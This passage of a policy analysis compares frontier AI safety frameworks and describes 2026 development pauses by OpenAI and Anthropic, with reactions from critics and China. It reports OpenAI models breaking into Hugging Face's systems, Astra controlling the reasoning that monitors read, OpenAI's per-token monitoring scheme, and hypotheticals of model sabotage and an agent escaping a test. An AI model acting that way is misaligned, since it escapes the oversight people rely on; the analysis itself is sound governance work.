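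One convincing point in the reply is that Anthropic withdrew the promise before the condition for a pause had clearly been met, so it didn't secretly continue training when its own policy required it to stop. Openly withdrawing an unworkable promise is also better than redefining "adequate" until any safeguard qualifies.

The argument that the framework is a living document is weaker, because in October 2024 Anthropic presented the commitment not to train or deploy as unchanged even as the details became more flexible. People who relied on that commitment could reasonably have expected Anthropic to change its tests and safeguards, but not to drop the consequence of failing to meet them. Disclosure is also a poor substitute for a pause, because a company can accurately report a danger while continuing to create it.

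The dispute continued after the policy changed. Nolan (2026) reports in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model* that the AI safety community, once Anthropic's closest ally, was increasingly critical of the company when it announced its release hold in November. The hold doesn't restore the old promise, which also covered training.

Anthropic still has obligations outside its policy, under the Seoul commitments and the European Union's Code of Practice, that can require it to stop developing a model that is too risky. Anthropic can influence both obligations by choosing where to set its limits, but the European Commission can challenge its judgement.

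The dispute also shows how easily a company can withdraw a voluntary promise to halt development. Anthropic's chief executive and Responsible Scaling Officer propose changes to the policy, and the board approves them after consulting the Long-Term Benefit Trust. The company can publish the new version on the day it takes effect. A required notice period, such as six months, would make any promise to pause more credible because Anthropic could not remove the promise shortly before it applied.

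### One model under the four frameworks

The differences are easiest to see in a hypothetical case. A company trains a model that can replace its entire research staff at the same cost. The company's security is at RAND Level 3, so it can stop criminal syndicates from stealing the weights, but not the most capable states. The company can't yet show that the model won't sabotage its research. A rival with weaker safeguards is three months from building an equally capable model.

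**OpenAI.** The answer depends on whether the model counts as Critical for AI self-improvement. OpenAI describes that level as fully automated AI research, which fits this case. But its early sign is an agent that surpasses human research scientists, so a model that only replaces them might not qualify. The other sign, progress at five times the 2024 rate for several months, might not appear until later.

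If OpenAI rated the model Critical, or forecast that it would soon reach that level, the framework would require stronger safeguards during development. A Critical rating would also require OpenAI to halt development, because version 2 specifies no safeguards for that level. The exception for careless rivals would not apply yet, because the rival hasn't built its model. The exception might apply in three months, if OpenAI could meet its conditions.

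If OpenAI rated the model only High, it could continue training once its security met the High standard. The framework would not clearly require any further safeguards, even for release, because a High rating in self-improvement triggers only security controls. For the same model, development could therefore halt completely or continue almost uninterrupted, depending on how OpenAI interpreted one definition.

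Under Google DeepMind's framework, the model meets the Critical Capability Level for automated AI research, for which Google recommends security at RAND Level 4. The company would have to either improve its security before continuing development or decide that its existing security was adequate. It couldn't justify that decision by pointing to weaker protection of similar models, since no similar models exist yet, but the framework would let it give another reason.

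Google would also need to accept a safety case before releasing the model or using it to automate AI research. It would be difficult to accept one without evidence about sabotage. Google's human researchers could keep training the model in the meantime, so its release and its most important internal use would be on hold.

Although the model is "highly capable", neither of Anthropic's promises to delay is likely to apply. The policy doesn't define "soon", but three months would probably count, so Anthropic couldn't claim a clear lead. The promise to match competitors with strong safeguards doesn't apply because the rival's are weak.

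Anthropic would have to carry out its security and monitoring plans and report on the risks. If it justified continuing development mainly by pointing to a rival, the board and the Trust would have to approve the Risk Report. The report would also have to compare the two companies' safeguards, explain the benefits of continuing and describe what Anthropic had done to encourage regulation. The company would "strongly consider" pausing, but its policy would allow it to continue.

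**The Shanghai framework.** A model that researches openly and with human approval doesn't show the behaviour that Chen and colleagues test for under uncontrolled AI research. The missing evidence about sabotage might still put it in the yellow zone, which calls for stronger mitigations and controlled deployment. If the developer judged the remaining risk intolerable, the model would be in the red zone and the developer should suspend development, deployment or both. The AI-45° law would add only that capability had jumped ahead of safety and that the developer should rebalance them over time.

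| Framework | Must training stop? | Must use for automated research stop? | Must release wait? |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI, if Critical | Yes, until adequate safeguards exist | Yes | Yes |
| OpenAI, if High | Only until security meets the High standard | No clear requirement | No clear requirement |
| Google DeepMind | Only if Google judges the security inadequate | Yes, until Google accepts a safety case | Yes, until Google accepts a safety case |
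| Anthropic | No, but it would strongly consider a pause | No, but it would strongly consider a pause | No, but it would strongly consider a pause |
| Shanghai, yellow zone | No | No, but with stronger controls | No, but with stronger controls |
| Shanghai, red zone | Possibly; the developer may suspend deployment instead | Possibly | Possibly |

Of the frameworks compared here, Anthropic's depends most on a rival's progress and safeguards. If the rival had excellent safeguards, Anthropic would have to delay development until its own were at least as good overall. If the rival were two years behind and had weak safeguards, the delay would last until Anthropic could make a strong argument that catastrophic risk was contained.

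Even then, the duty might not last until the model was safe. After 21 months, the rival would again be three months away. Anthropic could decide that it no longer had a significant lead and resume development while the same safeguards were still incomplete.

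## How OpenAI and Anthropic held back models in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic held back powerful models in 2026. Anthropic restricted a model in April because it was so good at hacking, OpenAI slowed its training in August, and Anthropic postponed the training of its next model in November. A written commitment partly explains OpenAI's decision but neither of Anthropic's.

### Claude Mythos Preview

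In April, Anthropic limited access to its new model, Claude Mythos Preview, citing a leap in hacking ability. It gave the model to selected organisations through a programme called Project Glasswing so that they could secure their own software. Anthropic held back the model's general release but went on developing other models.

In *Are Mythos' cyber capabilities overhyped?* (2026), Epoch AI, an organisation that studies trends in AI, reviewed the public evidence. It found a real jump in Mythos' ability to exploit software flaws, about seven months ahead of the trend, but an unclear practical gain in finding them. This supports a restricted release, because a model that makes flaws easier to exploit is most dangerous while many remain unfixed, and early access gives defenders time to fix some.

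Anthropic decided on the restriction using its own judgement. No threshold in its policy triggered it, because none covers cyberattack. OpenAI's framework requires misuse safeguards before the release of a model rated High for cyberattack. One option is to give access only to trusted users, which is roughly what Anthropic did.

The lack of a threshold mattered more when Anthropic had to decide how to end the restriction. On 9 June it released Claude Fable 5, a model of the same class, for general use. Safeguards sent some requests to a weaker model, but Anthropic's policy set no standard for how well those safeguards had to work. Axios' *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (2026) reported in August that Anthropic was working on new benchmarks for the latest cyber capabilities.

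### OpenAI's slowdown in August

After its models broke into Hugging Face's systems in July, OpenAI immediately stopped running frontier models in its research clusters wherever they could execute code or use tools with internet access. OpenAI then checked each kind of work separately before letting it resume.

OpenAI warned on 7 August that Astra might be Critical for cyberattack. It said it would slow the model's development until it had the right safeguards, as its framework required, according to Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026).

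On 18 August, OpenAI described a broader slowdown. It had paused reinforcement learning for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while staff trained smaller models and gathered more evidence of alignment, and OpenAI gave no start date. A significant number of Astra jobs were also waiting to move to more secure systems, with priority given to safety and alignment work.

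Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026) reports that the Preparedness Framework had committed OpenAI to pausing development once a model reached Critical. That commitment explains the restrictions on Astra, but it doesn't explain the two-week pause well. If the pause was over by 18 August, it began by about 4 August, and OpenAI didn't conclude that Astra might be Critical until the night of 6 August. Its staff may have seen early signs before then, but the company also gave other reasons for slowing down, including the break-in and rapid progress in its internal research.

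OpenAI also did not halt all work on Astra, as training that met its new security requirements could continue. The framework calls for a halt only until the company has specified adequate safeguards, so OpenAI could argue that setting those requirements was enough. OpenAI formally rated Astra Critical on 1 September and released it two days later, so that rating caused little or no further delay.

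The framework still gave OpenAI a reason to test for a defined level of hacking ability and made it hard to defend doing nothing about the result. I doubt it would have produced the rest of the slowdown by itself.

One result was that OpenAI greatly expanded its monitoring. It had previously monitored the internal work it considered riskiest, but not every training run or test in which a model used tools. Under the new system, detectors inspect a model's internal activity at every token (a word or part of a word) and pass possible problems to more powerful automated investigators. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes. If the alert suggests that a model has crossed an important security boundary, staff are expected to pause the work unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that it is a false alarm.

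This monitoring uses about 20% as much computing power as the model activity it covers. If the two had to share a fixed supply of chips, monitoring would take about 17% of them (0.2/1.2). It also continues to use computing power after a pause ends, so over a year or two it could slow the company more than the two lost weeks.

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September, 27 days after its first public warning. By then, OpenAI required new models to go through an alignment evaluation that could block their internal use, and it was monitoring for misaligned behaviour when customers used Astra with tools. In a simulation of more than 54,000 internal coding tasks, OpenAI found that Astra received about half as many flags for serious misaligned behaviour as its predecessor. The number of flags may have fallen by more than the number of problems, because Astra is also better at controlling the written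 reasoning that monitors read.

### Anthropic's three delays

After OpenAI's pause, Anthropic initially said it didn't need one because its guardrails prevented the kind of misaligned behaviour that might require a pause, according to Axios' *OpenAI blinks first in AI safety standoff* (2026). Three months later, Anthropic announced its own delay.

Amodei's essay of 30 November describes three separate measures.

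| What Anthropic held back | For how long | Stated reason |
|---|---|---|
| Pretraining of its next model | At least six weeks, from November to January | To improve alignment and the security of the model weights |
| General release of new frontier models | Until its misuse classifiers are good enough | The classifiers did not meet the standard that more capable models need |
| Full internal use of one frontier model | Not stated | To continue testing and strengthen monitoring and controls |

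Postponing pretraining halts development because pretraining is the first stage of training. The second measure holds back a model's release, and the third limits what Anthropic's own staff can do with a finished model.

The six-week pause applies to pretraining, according to the essay's own words, quoted on the forum LessWrong in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026). Johnson, however, described it as a delay to a model's public release, and the headline on Nolan's report also referred to a paused release. *Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) noted on 3 December, when pretraining was still planned to start in January, that customers can still use Anthropic's existing models.

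Anthropic is also moving more than 100 technical employees, including several senior leaders, from its model-building teams to areas such as alignment and security. It had already moved dozens. These transfers could slow its progress for longer than the delay does, because the staff may still be working on safety when pretraining begins.

Anthropic's policy allowed the pretraining delay but did not require it, leaving the choice to the company's executives. Its promise to delay when the company has a clear lead applies only to models at the threshold for automated AI research, and Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. He says that no incident prompted the decision, and that Anthropic had recently decided to require higher standards for its next generation of models.

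Recent evidence suggests that Anthropic is closer to that threshold than it was. ABC News' *Anthropic delays the training of its latest AI model over safety concerns* (2026) reports that METR reviewed the company's internal data a few weeks earlier and estimated that Anthropic was improving its models' performance on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as a year before. METR believed that help from AI accounted for much of the difference.

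Anthropic's threshold also involves a doubling, but the two measures differ. The threshold concerns overall progress, which may not have accelerated as much as progress on well-specified tasks. But its baseline is progress without significant help from AI, and Anthropic may already have had some of that help a year ago, in which case METR's comparison would understate the speed-up. Even if Anthropic had crossed the threshold, its policy would not have required a delay with rivals so close behind.

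Amodei calls a six-week delay "very substantial" in this race. If Anthropic were three months ahead of its nearest American rival, the delay would use up nearly half of its lead. He puts the usual American lead over Chinese models at no more than 6 to 12 months, and six weeks is about 12% to 23% of that.

### The 14-day wait

Anthropic will also try waiting 14 days after training a model that "advances the frontier" before using it in research to make future models more capable (Lotz, 2026, *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*). Amodei wants the law to require a longer wait, perhaps 60 to 90 days, when a model is significantly more powerful than the last.

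The purpose is to limit recursive self-improvement. If each model helps build the next one faster, the time between generations could shrink to weeks or days. A fixed wait has little effect on slow development but becomes the main limit when development is very fast. The table assumes, for illustration, that work on each generation can't start until the wait for the previous one is over.

| Time needed to build the next model | Generations a year with no wait | With a 14-day wait | With a 90-day wait |
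|---|---|---|---|
| 90 days | 4.1 | 3.5 | 2.0 |
| 30 days | 12.2 | 8.3 | 3.0 |
| 5 days | 73.0 | 19.2 | 3.8 |

Even if building a model took no time, a 90-day wait would allow only about four generations a year, while a 14-day wait would allow 26. The wait in Anthropic's trial is therefore far too short to prevent very rapid self-improvement, though the trial may show whether a waiting period is workable.

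A real waiting period would also be easier to get around than the table suggests. Staff could use an older model to help them start on the next one during the wait, and a company could try to make a bigger advance with each generation. Anthropic also decides which of its models advance the frontier, so outsiders would need access to its records to know whether it had applied the rule.

### Reactions to the companies' decisions

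Some people concerned about AI risk welcomed Anthropic's announcement. In the comments on StanislavKrym's post, RogerDearnaley pointed to the staff transfers and better security as further sacrifices. He defended Anthropic's refusal to stop alone, saying that stopping would be a bad bet if the company had an 80% chance of building advanced AI safely and its rivals only 60%. Someone who thought Anthropic no safer than its rivals would have no reason to accept this argument.

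Another commenter, Archimedes, asked whether the delay was "safety-washing". Anthropic might have just finished pretraining one generation of models and planned to use its computers for later stages of training anyway. Readers can't tell from the announcement, but METR's evaluators inside the company might be able to find out by comparing the new timetable with the old one and checking what the computers are doing.

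Anthropic's shares, which had been trading for less than two weeks, rose 15.9% on the day it announced the delay. One day's trading is weak evidence of why the shares rose, but it suggests that a company can announce a delay of this length without alarming its shareholders.

Mowshowitz objects to Anthropic's whole strategy. Amodei hopes to start a "race to the top", in which Anthropic adopts good safety practices and competition for staff and customers pushes other companies to copy them. Mowshowitz agrees this can happen, but he considers even Anthropic's standards "woefully inadequate" and argues that the company also makes everyone else hurry by competing at the frontier. He supports several of Amodei's legal proposals, including letting states pass stricter laws and keeping companies liable for harm they cause through carelessness.

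Other critics had already demanded much more than a 14-day wait. When Anthropic's shares began trading on 19 November, more than 100 people protested outside its headquarters and called for a ban on recursive self-improvement. Jacob Coxon, who had resigned from the company over safety, was one of the speakers.

Some evidence suggests that companies influence one another. Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX both responded favourably to Amodei's first essay on pacing, in September, and Axios reports that the frontier companies have signed a joint letter about it. Signing a letter is much easier than delaying a model, though. Axios gave OpenAI and Anthropic as its examples of companies slowing releases or pausing work in August. Google DeepMind has not taken part in the public argument over such delays in the same way.

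In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) objects to companies setting the pace at all. He agrees with Amodei that commercial competition makes the risks worse, but points out that Anthropic was winning that competition and preparing to sell shares to the public. Even if Amodei's concern is sincere, Karpf sees no reason to trust the industry to police itself.

Amodei also wants legislation, so the disagreement is partly about who should write the rules. He has suggested that the law could slow AI either by limiting the computing power companies use for AI research or by blocking the training or release of models that reach certain capability thresholds without matching improvements in safety. He prefers the second option because it rewards companies for making their models safer, and he suggests that a federal testing centre could decide when a pause is necessary. Such a law would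 be much stronger than the bill Anthropic had been circulating in Congress.

Until such a law exists, companies will set the pace, whether or not they should. Amodei has long said that government is slow. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he compared political institutions to a tree-like creature in *The Lord of the Rings* that takes a whole day to say hello.

### Slowing down without stopping

*We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) defines pacing as building AI at a "balanced rate". Amodei wants capabilities to advance slowly enough for risk prevention to keep up, which is very close to the AI-45° law. He says this doesn't mean halting training, but that companies should take enough time to align and protect their models and let outside evaluators confirm that they have.

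He had not always thought slowing down was useful. When others called for a pause in 2023, he writes, models were too weak to deceive people or act coherently in the world, so researchers would have learned little from the extra time. He compares such research to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. Current models show these behaviours, and he believes an extra year or two of research before models reach critical capability levels could greatly reduce the risk.

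Anthropic's six-week delay is small by that standard, about 12% of one year and 6% of two. Amodei's argument therefore seems to require either many such delays or a coordinated slowdown, and in the essay he proposes the slowdown. His plan starts with evaluators inside each company, followed by common standards and limits among companies in democratic countries, and then an agreement with authoritarian governments. Some coordination between competitors would be legally difficult, so he says it would need government support.

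In the November essay, Amodei gives three reasons for not stopping altogether: authoritarian states might build advanced AI first, the world would miss out on great benefits, and he thinks it is possible to build AI safely. The first is a strong objection to one company or country stopping alone, but it would be much weaker against a stop that China also joined and both sides could verify. A temporary stop would mostly postpone the benefits, although patients who died in the meantime would never receive them.

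The third reason is the most important. People who agree with Amodei that careful work can make the risks "very small" will see a long stop as a waste. Others think that nobody yet knows how to control much more capable systems and that learning how might take decades, so they will see six weeks of better security as irrelevant.

### China, export controls and the incident hotline

Amodei thinks that slowing AI worldwide will require cooperation with China, but he also wants the United States to keep restricting China's access to computing power. *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script* (Stan, 2026) reports that in his September essay he asked Washington not to sell China powerful AI chips or the equipment to make them, and to crack down on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. He thinks a Chinese lead in AI would be a grave danger to the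 world, and that a larger American lead would give American companies more room to slow down without falling behind.

China's commerce ministry called the essay proof that the United States was seeking "technological hegemony". ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026) quotes foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun as saying that fearmongering and confrontation would only disrupt global governance of AI. The state-run Global Times called the essay a "Cold War playbook".

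Chinese researchers quoted in the same newspaper made more specific criticisms. Xiang Ligang, a technology policy commentator, said that Amodei admitted he needed China's cooperation while openly trying to widen the American lead. Xiao Qian of Tsinghua University noted that Anthropic competes with Chinese open-source models, so it would profit from the restrictions it recommends. That gives Chinese readers a good reason to doubt Amodei's motives, though it doesn't make his argument wrong.

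Lizzi C. Lee of the Asia Society Policy Institute asked what cooperation would look like if the United States also limited China's access to advanced computing. The answer depends partly on whether the restrictions are negotiable. If Washington will keep them whatever China does, a Chinese promise to slow down would not ease them and could leave China permanently behind. Salib (2026) argues in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* that China won't accept a deal that makes it permanently second, and that the United States should threaten to slow China's progress to get a mutual agreement. For that to work, China would have to believe that agreeing would spare it the threatened restrictions. Amodei instead proposes keeping export controls in place while negotiating.

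The two governments have since taken one small step. After Xi Jinping visited Washington in September, the White House said the countries had agreed to set up a "bilateral communication channel" for AI incidents, according to *China, US to open AI ‘comm channel’* (2026). Xi said during the visit that AI must develop under human control. ABC News' *China and the US agree to set up a new AI safety* (2026) reports that they also agreed to speed up work on military crisis communications. Amodei welcomed the channel in his November essay and called it a hotline.

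A hotline could prevent a dangerous misunderstanding. If an American company's AI agent escaped from a test and attacked a Chinese power company, Washington could explain that the attack was an accident and help stop it. But exchanging information about incidents wouldn't limit what either country trains or show Beijing whether an American company had really delayed its next model.

Chinese developers can also hold models back without an agreement. In August, Z.AI delayed publishing the weights of GLM-5.3 for two weeks because of the same concern about hacking that led Anthropic to restrict Mythos Preview. Briefly delaying the release of a finished model is a much smaller concession than postponing the training of the next one.
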